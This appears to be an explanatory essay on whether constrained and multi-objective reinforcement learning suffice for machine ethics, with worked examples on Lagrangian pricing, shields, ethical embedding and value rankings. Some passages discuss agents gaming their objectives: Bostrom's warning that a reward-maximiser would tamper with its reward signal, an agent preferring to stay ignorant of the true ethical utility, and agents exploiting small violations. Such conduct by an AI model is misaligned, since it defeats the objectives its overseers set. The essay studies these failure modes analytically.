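# Are constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning enough for machine ethics, and how should ethics be written as objectives and constraints?

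## Reinforcement learning with several goals and with constraints

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents act or decide ethically. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The two variants that matter most for ethics are multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate score for each goal, and constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one score while holding others within limits. Researchers disagree about how much of machine ethics these methods already cover.

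### Behaving ethically and deciding ethically

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes the field as the study of how autonomous systems can accomplish ethical behaviour. An older definition, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, goes further, requiring machines to have ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, and to act responsibly "through their own ethical decision making". Chaput's thesis chapter, *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, quotes this definition alongside the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety. An explicit agent can identify ethical information in a situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand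 is ethical only in the implicit sense. A method could be sufficient for building implicit agents and still not meet the Andersons' definition.

Researchers also disagree about where the ethics should come from. A top-down approach turns a moral theory or a set of rules into something a machine can execute. Engineers can then read the rules, and can sometimes prove that the machine stays within them. But rules can conflict, as when Chaput imagines a drone with one rule to protect lives and another to protect the country's defences. One missile is heading for a hospital and another for a military site, and the drone can stop only one. Fixed rules also don't adapt when a society's views change.

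A bottom-up approach learns ethical behaviour from data or experience. One system, GenEth, infers a logical formula from ethicists' decisions on sample cases. Another adds a term to an agent's reward for behaving like an average human, but this standard includes average humans' faults, such as sometimes driving too fast. Hybrids combine learning with explicit rules. Vishwanath and colleagues classify most reinforcement learning work as bottom-up and some as hybrid. The bottom-up label fits loosely, because the agent learns from experience but often through a reward written by a person who may have had a rule or a theory in mind.

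### A single reward

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town square. The shortcut through a crowd takes four steps, and the route around the crowd takes ten. To let the robot learn, engineers describe its situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the robot and the people are), a set of actions (the moves open to the robot), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

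A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. It may specify one action or give each action a probability. One trip from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) once per step of delay. If delivery earns 20 points and γ is 0.9, a parcel that arrives on the fourth step is worth about 14.6 points and one that arrives on the tenth about 7.7, so discounting by itself gives the robot a reason to hurry.

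To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits discounting and instead subtracts one point per step. The short cut then has a return of 20 − 4 = 16, and the way round has a return of 20 − 10 = 10. Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Here, the robot does this by going through the crowd every time, even if it jostles someone on about half of its crossings, because jostling doesn't affect the reward.

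The obvious fix is to deduct points for each person the robot jostles. Engineers pick a penalty, train the robot, and change the penalty if they dislike how it behaves. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "semi-blind manual process". Its more serious objection is that the engineer makes the trade-off in place of the people entitled to make it, and has to guess both their preferences and how the penalty will change the robot's behaviour.

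### Several rewards and the weighted sum

In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. Let R1 be the delivery reward from before, and let R2 be −1 for each person jostled. The short cut now has the expected value (16, −0.5) and the way round has (10, 0). The short cut is better for deliveries and the way round is better for pedestrians, so we can't rank them from these values alone.

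We can still rule some policies out. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A robot that wanders through the crowd for twelve steps and jostles one person per trip scores (8, −1). Both other routes dominate this one, so neither objective gives a reason to choose it. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies.

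Someone still has to pick a point on the front. The most common method is a weighted sum, w1·R1 + w2·R2, which turns the list back into one number, a step called scalarisation. The short cut scores 16·w1 − 0.5·w2 and the way round scores 10·w1, so they tie when w2 is twelve times w1. The weights set how many delivery points a jostled person counts for. The robot takes the short cut if that number is less than twelve and goes round if it is more.

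The example also supports Hayes and colleagues' warning that behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. Raising the exchange rate from 2 to 11 does not help the pedestrians, but a further increase to 13 keeps the robot out of the crowd.

Separate scores also make it easier to explain a decision afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot had a single score, it could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate of that risk, or the importance the robot gave it. However, some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of rewards.

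### A limit and the price that enforces it

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on a cost instead of giving it a weight. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with an added cost, which accumulates over the episode as reward does, and a ceiling d on the expected total cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states the task as maximising J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where π is the policy, J its expected return and J_C its expected cost.

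Let the cost be the number of people jostled, and let the limit d be 0.1, or one person per ten trips. The short cut has an expected cost of 0.5, which is over the limit. The way round complies and returns 10. But the best permitted policy takes the short cut on one trip in five, chosen at random, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of 11.2. The optimal robot still sometimes walks into the crowd because the limit applies to the average cost, not to each trip.

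The usual way to find such a policy is the Lagrangian method, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It replaces the limit with a price, written λ, for each unit of cost, and lets training discover the price:

1. Start with some price, say zero.
2. Train the policy with an ordinary algorithm on the adjusted reward R − λC, the task reward minus the price times the cost.
3. Measure the expected cost of the resulting policy.
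4. Change the price by η·(J_C − d), where η is a step size. The price rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under, but never drops below zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm, calls this scheme the canonical first-order approach and says that many safe reinforcement learning algorithms are based on it. The table shows the scheme applied to the parcel robot with η = 12.5, assuming for simplicity that the robot finds the best route for the current penalty in each round.

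| Round | Price λ | Short cut, adjusted return | Way round, adjusted return | Route taken | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 10 | short cut | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 13.5 | 10 | short cut | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 10 | short cut | 0.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 8.5 | 10 | way round | 0 | 13.75 |
| 5 | 13.75 | 9.1 | 10 | way round | 0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 9.75 | 10 | way round | 0 | 11.25 |
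| 7 | 11.25 | 10.4 | 10 | short cut | 0.5 | 16.25 |
| 8 | 16.25 | 7.9 | 10 | way round | 0 | 15 |

The price climbs and then oscillates around 12, the exchange rate at which the routes scored equally under the weighted sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the ideal value the shadow price of the constraint. It measures how much more the robot could earn per unit if the limit were relaxed slightly: raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 would let it earn another 1.2 points, which is 12 per unit. The weighted sum and the limit are therefore closely related. The designer sets the price when using a weighted sum and the permitted amount of jostling when using a limit, and in each case the other quantity follows from that choice.

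*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original, and that the method converges on the optimal policy given unlimited data. The table shows what can go wrong on the way. From round 4 onwards, the penalty weight repeats a five-round cycle in which the policy takes short cuts in one round. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.1, but each policy in it goes through the crowd on either every trip or none.

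Real learners change their policies gradually, and smaller steps reduce the oscillation, but it also occurs outside the toy example. Stooke and colleagues saw the constrained quantity and its Lagrange multiplier oscillate throughout training on a simulated robot task. They attributed this to the multiplier responding only to accumulated past overruns, so that it lags behind the behaviour it is supposed to correct. They added terms from control engineering for the current size of the overrun and how fast it is changing, which damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the multiplier, so far tested only in simulation.

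### Limits during training, and shields

A limit on the final policy does not restrict the policies used during training. That may not matter in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real square knocks into real people in rounds 1 to 3. Stooke and colleagues therefore distinguish finding a final policy that respects the limit from the harder problem of keeping every intermediate policy within it as well. They point out that convergence proofs have relied on changing the weight on the penalty more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

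Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that keep an agent from harmful behaviour, in some cases while it is still learning. But even a limit on every intermediate policy restricts only an average. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a stricter definition, which requires the agent to satisfy a formal safety specification throughout learning and execution. They write the specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds.

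A shield enforces the specification in one of two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both should interfere only when necessary.

A shield has to check more than whether the next step is a violation, since a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute the shield by working backwards from the states that violate the specification. The algorithm marks those states, then marks every state from which the environment could push the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of all marked states, whatever the environment does next.

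Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone that shared its airspace with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed, in training or afterwards, and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a grid world with lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training, so a good score on the task is poor evidence of safety.

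A shield's guarantee holds only relative to a model of the world, so the shield cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian whom the vision system has mistaken for a lamp post. If no safe action exists, no shield exists, and the practical answer is to lower the requirement, for example by letting the shield accept actions whose risk stays under a threshold. In a second drone experiment, with gusts of wind near buildings, Könighofer and colleagues found that shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent gave faster learning and higher reward than using no shield or using a zero-risk shield that forced the drone to take a long detour.

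An agent can exceed such a threshold even if a shield of this kind permits every action it takes. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent could still keep the risk low from then on, but does not count the risks already taken. In one of their examples, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the specification allows a 10 per cent risk over four steps, and the shield permits the action every time. An agent that takes it at all four steps runs a total risk of about 34 per cent.

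Shields also suit prohibitions better than duties to bring something about. A shield can block an action that would violate "never push anyone", but no single step violates "get the person out of the water eventually". The shield can still keep the agent away from states in which a rescue has become impossible.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a case that contains both sorts of duty. A robot must carry a package over a narrow bridge, where it might push people into the river, and where others may fall in and drown unless it rescues them. With separate rewards, the moral score drops by one for a push and rises by one when everybody is out of the water. With constraints, pushing and drowning each have a cost and a limit on that cost. If both limits are zero, every action may be impermissible when the only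 way to reach a drowning person is to push past someone else. Setting the limit at zero for pushing and at one for drowning gives priority to not causing harm directly. Dargasz doubts that rescue should be a constraint, since it seems more like a second task for which the robot should put the package down.

All of these are correct uses of the methods, but they produce different robots. Vishwanath and colleagues hold that such methods can already produce much ethical behaviour and that the field should treat this as established. The remaining questions are whether the methods are enough, which duties should be goals and which should be limits, how strict the limits should be, and who should set them.

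## The case that existing methods are enough

Vishwanath and colleagues want the field to treat as established that "much by way of ethical behaviour can be achieved by appropriate application" of constrained multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning. They argue that researchers who work with these techniques should now turn to how objectives and constraints can represent ethics.

The claim covers "much" rather than "all", and it depends on designers applying the techniques appropriately. A designer could, for instance, set a penalty too low to deter anything. The claim is also about behaviour, so it fits implicit ethical agents better than explicit ones.

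Vishwanath and colleagues also don't think that machine ethics is solved. They say that how to evaluate these agents systematically is an open problem, ask for closer ties with moral philosophy and moral psychology, and urge researchers to report whose ethics they have assumed. Someone could accept the claim and still believe that most of the work remains to be done.

The argument is largely that the problems in machine ethics fit existing categories of reinforcement learning. Many of the reviewed systems had an ethical signal as well as the ordinary reward for profit or efficiency. An agent with two reward signals faces a multi-objective problem, whatever the second signal represents. Other systems only prohibited bad conduct, sometimes through a penalty, and a prohibition is a constraint. If the agent must also obey the prohibition while learning, the problem belongs to safe reinforcement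 learning.

Each of these fields already has algorithms, and they work the same way whatever the numbers mean. The Lagrangian method keeps the parcel robot under its limit whether the cost counts jostled pedestrians or worn tyres. If that is right, we would learn little about ethics from another demonstration that an agent can learn to avoid a penalised square. It would be more informative to work out what should count as jostling and how much of it to allow.

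Vishwanath and colleagues also found a group of multi-agent systems in which behaving ethically means maximising the benefit to a whole community, for example by sharing water among villages. They do not mention these systems in their central claim, which is most plausible for duties that a designer can write as a score or a limit for one agent.

### Earlier arguments

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) had already argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. They compared it with rule-based systems, in which engineers must encode the ethical rules in advance and the machine cannot act sensibly when the right rules are uncertain.

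They made that uncertainty part of the learning problem by using a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to infer the hidden part from what it observes. Here the hidden part includes the true ethical utility function, which measures how good each outcome really is.

Their first example, "Cake or Death", comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether baking people cakes or killing them is ethical, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. It earns one point per person for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one.

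| Policy | If baking is right | If killing is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking scores highest, and it still would with any penalty smaller than half a point. The example is deliberately silly, but it answers a real worry. In Armstrong's formulation, the agent maximised a blend of the candidate utility functions, each weighted by how likely the agent currently thought it was to be correct. Learning the truth would change the blend, so the agent could sometimes do better by staying ignorant. Abel and colleagues remove that incentive by keeping the objective fixed and letting only the agent's beliefs change. However, an agent with nobody to ask would kill, because killing scores 1.5 and the alternative scores 0.5.

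In their second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it doesn't know whether its owner values the object or the robot more. The short route may destroy the robot, while the long route carries a 5 per cent chance that the object burns. The robot loses half a point for asking. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first if there is a fire.

Their own numbers support this only for some of the robot's beliefs about what the owner prefers. If there is a fire, the long route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking is worth at most 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object, so at even odds it averages at most 5.6 and the robot should take the long route. Asking is best only if the robot is between about 63 and 97 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object. The slip is in the example, and the framework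 gives the right answer once someone does the sum. But modest changes in numbers that a designer made up can change which choice counts as "ethical".

Abel and colleagues also replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser would tamper with its own reward signal. They answered that this applies to an agent that maximises the rewards it observes, whereas an agent that knows its reward function judges its plans by that function, including any plan to change it. They conceded that solving partially observable problems exactly is infeasible in general, and listed good approximations as an open problem. Their paper is therefore a better argument that reinforcement learning can express ethics than that existing algorithms are sufficient.

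In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) made the case for several objectives. They observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising a single expected utility supports this poorly, and proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing between actions with a non-linear rule.

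A threshold is one such rule. Suppose three policies have task and ethics scores of (10, 0), (5, 4) and (0, 10), and an ethics score of 4 is good enough. The rule picks the policy with the best task score among those that reach 4, which is the middle one. No weighted sum selects it, because the weight on ethics, relative to the task, would have to be above 1.25 for the middle policy to beat the first and below 0.83 for it to beat the last. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) later applied the multi-objective approach to pluralistic alignment, which means serving people whose values differ.

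### A Pac-Man that spares the ghosts

At about the same time, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues built a working system, which they described in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) and in a 2019 journal article. In their version of the arcade game, Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. For 40 frames after eating a special capsule, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 points each, but the researchers stipulated that it should not eat them.

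The researchers supplied demonstrations of play in which Pac-Man left the ghosts alone, rather than writing this constraint as a penalty. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstrations and trained one policy on it. They trained another policy on the ordinary game score. An orchestrator chooses between the two policies as the game goes on. One setting controls how much the constraint counts, and changing it produces either a Pac-Man that spares the ghosts or one that scores more points.

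This was an early sign that fairly standard components could learn a prohibition from examples and trade it off against a task. Nothing guaranteed that the prohibition would be obeyed, since Pac-Man was to avoid eating ghosts only "if possible". *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) also points out, in a philosophical critique of the approach, that the example has little ethical substance.

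### From a moral value to a reward

The most developed constructive result is the "ethical embedding" of Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) introduced it, and *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account, including the philosophy behind it. They calculate a sufficient weight for the ethical reward and prove that it works, whereas most systems with such a reward leave designers to guess the weight.

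They first define a moral value as a set of norms, each of which forbids, permits or requires an action, together with an evaluation function that scores actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). They include the evaluation function because norms alone can't express that some actions, such as giving to charity, are good without being obligatory. The two parts must be consistent, so a forbidden action must have a negative score and a required action must have a score of zero or more.

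Each part then becomes a reward. The norm component, R_N, is −1 for every norm the agent violates at a given step, whether by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something required. The praise component, R_E, equals the action's evaluation if that is positive and zero otherwise. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted therefore receive no penalty. The ethical reward is the sum R_N + R_E, and the task reward R_0 stays separate.

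Their running example is the public civility game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts a second agent if that agent is standing there, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Hitting the other agent violates a norm and scores −1, using the bin scores 1, and throwing the rubbish aside when nobody is there scores 0. For its own objective, the agent receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 at every other step.

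Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a policy as ethical if it never incurs a norm penalty and collects as much praise as any policy can. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return among the ethical policies. An agent that hurts nobody but leaves the rubbish lying around is not ethical by this definition. The researchers acknowledge that the definition may look too restrictive, but defend it on the grounds that their proofs need it.

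The standard is also strict in that a robot with an ethical policy in this sense never violates a norm. Norm penalties are never positive, so they can average zero only if they are zero on every trip that has any chance of occurring. By contrast, a limit on average jostling still let the parcel robot into the crowd on some trips.

### Why a finite weight is enough

The next step is to combine the two rewards as R_0 + w(R_N + R_E) and find a weight w that makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Suppose there are only two policies, one worth 10 on the task and 4 on ethics, the other worth 7 and 10. They score 10 + 4w and 7 + 10w, so the more ethical policy scores higher when w is above 0.5.

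In general, the weight has to exceed the ratio of the task reward the agent gains by misbehaving to the ethical reward it loses. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state), so these ratios have a maximum. Any weight above that maximum makes the ethical-optimal policy score higher than every unethical policy. Policies that choose at random can't do better, because their scores are averages of deterministic policies' scores. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, so the one with the highest task reward scores highest among them.

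When the choices are continuous, there may be no finite weight on ethical reward that prevents every violation. Suppose a car can exceed the safe speed by any amount x, which saves √x minutes and reduces its ethical reward by x. If ethical reward has weight w, the car's best choice is x = 1/(4w²). It exceeds the safe speed by 0.0025 with a weight of 10 and by 0.000025 with a weight of 100, but no finite weight brings the excess to zero. Small violations save a lot of time relative to the ethical reward they lose, and the car can always choose a smaller one. If it had to choose from a finite list of speeds, a large enough weight would stop it from speeding.

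The proof also assumes that ethical behaviour is possible, meaning that at least one policy breaks no norms and still earns the maximum praise. Suppose a robot could do one good deed without breaking any norms, or three good deeds if it broke one. Its ethical reward would be 1 in the first case and 3 − 1 = 2 in the second, so maximising the ethical reward would make it break the norm. The assumption excludes this situation, as well as that of the robot on the narrow bridge that can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else aside.

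Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately set such dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He reasons that a true dilemma has good arguments for each option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a theorem, but the guarantee then covers only cases in which duties are compatible with one another, even if they conflict with the agent's own goals.

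### Finding the weight

Even 100 states with four actions each give 4^100 deterministic policies, which is too many to compare one by one. The algorithm instead computes the convex hull, which here means the set of policies that are best for at least one positive choice of weights. As the weight on ethics rises from zero, the best policy changes along the hull, each time giving up some task reward for more ethical reward. The last change is from the second most ethical policy on the hull to the most ethical, so the designer has to set the weight above the value at which those two tie.

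The weight should be calculated only from policies on the hull. If a policy worth (7.2, 9) were added to the earlier pair of (10, 4) and (7, 10), it would be the second most ethical and would tie with the most ethical at a weight of 0.2. But even a weight of 0.3 would be too low, because the least ethical policy would score 11.2 and the most ethical only 10. The new policy is not best at any weight, so it is not on the hull and the algorithm excludes it. A policy worth (8, 9) would be on the hull and nearly as ethical as the best, so it would raise the required weight from 0.5 to 1.

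For the parcel robot, the same calculation gives the exchange rate of 12 from the previous section. The civility game has three policies on its hull, with these values:

| Policy | Own objective | Ethics | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: clears its path regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
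| Ethical: always takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a weight of 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent learned the ethical policy, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. If a designer had guessed a weight of 5, the agent would have learned to throw rubbish at someone on about half of its trips.

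The weight of 7 depends partly on the discount factor, so it does not measure the moral importance of civility. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.7, which penalises delay heavily. The values in the table are consistent with an unethical agent that reaches its goal after three steps and an ethical one that needs five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same three behaviours would need a weight of only about 3.6, although the rubbish and the person it hits would be the same.

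The method has also worked in "vegan" Pac-Man. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) reports using the same kind of linear weighting, but replacing the simple ban on eating ghosts with a more complex set of norms about benevolence. Pac-Man behaved just as it did under the ban.

Although the algorithm has already found the ethical policy on the hull, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still use a weight to combine the rewards, because a single reward lets the agent learn with ordinary algorithms. In their view, the designer sets up an environment that rewards good behaviour, and the agent is free to misbehave in it. The agent is also free to misbehave during training, so a designer who needs safety at that stage has to add something like a shield.

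They also say that constrained Markov decision processes cannot give ethics the priority over the task that they want. This seems too strong. A designer who already knew the largest attainable amount of praise could require at least that amount, allow no norm violations, and maximise the task reward within both constraints. The practical difference is that ethical embedding computes the attainable amount itself.

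### Several ranked values

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method from one moral value to a ranked list of values. The agent's own goal is on the list as "achievement" and can take any place except the first. An ethical policy is now one that ranks highest in a lexicographic ordering, which compares policies on the top value first and uses each later value to break remaining ties.

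Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can reproduce this rule in any finite environment, even though it looks like the kind of non-linear rule that Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues had in mind. They start with the two lowest values on the list and find a weight large enough for the higher one to prevail, as in the case of a single moral value. They then merge the two into one reward, treat that reward as the new "task", find a weight for the next value up, and continue to the top.

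An example from the paper shows how this works for a choice between four actions. The scores are listed here from the most important value to the least.

| Action | Scores by rank | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 843 | 47 |
| B | 8, 1, −2 | 808 | 33 |
| C | 2, 5, 3 | 253 | 26 |
| D | −1, 5, 4 | −46 | 15 |

A and B tie on the top value, and A is better on the next. Both sets of weights put the four actions in the right order, so the ranking doesn't require enormous weights. This is consistent with the earlier example in which no weight could select the middle policy. A strict ranking always picks an end point of the hull, whereas a rule that requires "enough" ethics and then optimizes for the task may pick a policy that is not on the hull.

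The ranked version also drops the assumption that flawless behaviour is possible. Some policy always ranks first, even if every available policy does some harm. If a car cannot avoid risk to pedestrians, the ethical policy is the one with the least expected harm, with comfort and speed as tie-breakers. The theorem therefore applies more widely, but "ethical" now means only "best according to this ranking".

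Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a small grid. The car gets 14 achievement points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every step before that. It also loses 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area and 10 safety points for running into a pedestrian. Two pedestrians move around the grid, partly at random. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

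The hull contained 14 policies. A car that maximised only achievement would score 10 on that value, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety, which amounts to hitting three pedestrians in every four trips. The ethical policy scored 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety, which means it eliminated both kinds of harm. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained with these weights learned the ethical policy.

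Safety has the smallest weight although it ranks first. A collision already loses the car 10 points, so a weight of 0.55 is enough to outweigh anything the car could gain from one. The program was supposed to find the smallest suitable weights by minimising the ethical policy's weighted score. But that policy scores zero on comfort and safety, so its weighted score is 6 whatever those two weights are, and minimising it does nothing to keep them small. The ranking and the car's behaviour therefore show its priorities, but the weights do not.

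Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues published the full journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, in volume 351 of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They report that the car's ethical behaviour changes with how the values are ranked. A method that takes the ranking as an input should behave this way, and it puts the moral burden on whoever supplies that ranking.

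The main practical obstacle is computing time. In the 2023 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it on artificial grid worlds with two to nine objectives and two to nine cells along each dimension, 64 combinations in all. Half of the combinations took no more than 10 seconds, but 13 took over 10 hours. With seven cells per dimension, the average time to compute the hull rose as follows:

| Objectives | States | Time |
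|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Part of the increase comes from the number of states, which multiplies by seven with each new objective in this kind of world. Once the hull is available, choosing the ethical policy and calculating the weights takes a few milliseconds. If people change the ranking, the algorithm can reuse the hull and repeat only those two steps.

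Fewer than a million states is still tiny compared with what a robot with a camera faces. Large problems need neural networks, which usually find good policies but aren't guaranteed to find the optimal one, and the theorem covers only optimal policies. A near-optimal agent in the civility game might well skip the bin, since at a weight of 7.1 the regimented policy scores 2.28 and the ethical policy 2.29. Raising the weight would widen that gap. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recommend work on faster ways to compute hulls.

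Organisations might not want to commit to a ranking before they know what it entails. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fire service that wants a protocol that fits values such as professionalism and proximity to the public. They treat a protocol as a policy. In each situation, a forbidden action has probability 0, an obligatory action has probability 1, and a permitted action has a probability in between. Each action has a score from −1 to 1 for each value, and these scores are the rewards.

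They prove that finding protocols that fit several values is then a multi-objective reinforcement learning problem, if what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. Existing algorithms can compute the Pareto front, and the fire service's decision-makers choose a protocol from it. Vishwanath and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, which takes the algorithms as given and concentrates on deciding what the scores should be.

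## The case that this has not been established

Constrained and multi-objective methods may well produce much ethical behaviour. The empirical doubt is that nobody has yet shown that they do, because the published tests are few, small and hard to compare. Much of the evidence for this doubt comes from Vishwanath and colleagues themselves.

### What the review counted

A literature review searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 that mentioned reinforcement learning together with at least one of eight phrases, such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". The search returned 605 results. It is unclear how many papers remained after filtering, since the introduction gives 62, the description of the selection gives 48, and the table of methods lists 42 different papers. Even 62 papers would be a small base for calling something established.

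The evidence base is even smaller for the methods named in the claim. The table has 13 entries under multi-objective reinforcement learning, only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, and 14 under ordinary reinforcement learning. One of the three is about recommending films, and another is about teaching a simulated trader not to "spoof", which means placing orders it intends to cancel to mislead other traders. The third is a theoretical paper about what should count as acceptably safe.

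Four of the 13 multi-objective entries come from one team and use the public civility game, so the entries are not 13 independent tests. Another entry is about playing Tetris while respecting people's preferences about where colours go.

These counts understate what engineers know about the methods, because the search would miss any paper on constrained reinforcement learning that used none of the ethical phrases, and plenty of safety research uses none of them. But that research mostly shows that an agent can keep a cost under a limit. The sceptic wants to see tests of whether this carries over to moral duties.

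### Why a forbidden square proves so little

Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams seldom tested their agents in the same setting. Teams generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one built on a different theory or framework. An agent with no ethics is very easy to outperform. A parcel robot will jostle fewer people than a robot with no safeguards if it has a large enough penalty for jostling, a strict limit on it, or a shield, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

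Grid worlds with forbidden areas were a common example. The designer marks some squares, subtracts points whenever the agent steps on one, trains the agent, and reports that it now stays off them. The designer made the ethical decisions before training, by choosing which squares to forbid and how bad each one is, and by allowing no exceptions. Renaming the squares from "private garden" to "lava" would not change any number in the results. Vishwanath and colleagues often found it difficult to see such examples as examples of ethics rather than of safety, preferences or constraints in general.

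A map that never changes is also a problem, because the agent may have only memorised a route. A parcel robot that has learned to avoid the crowd by turning left at the fountain will walk into people when they gather on the left.

The review warns against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around the moral sensitivities and judgements of their developers. Suppose a team invents a dilemma, decides the right answer, rewards the agent for giving that answer and then tests whether it does. Nothing in this process could show the team that it was wrong about the ethics. Outsiders can't easily check either, because most of the reviewed papers do not state which ethics they implement.

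Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe a similar pattern across machine ethics. Researchers tend to test a system against what they started from, checking whether it obeys the rules or reproduces the human judgements. The field has no standard metric, many researchers write their own criteria, and the problems they test are often impossible to compare. Nearly half of the top-down papers in the survey had no evaluation. That figure shouldn't count against reinforcement learning, which Zhong and colleagues class as bottom-up, because most bottom-up papers included one.

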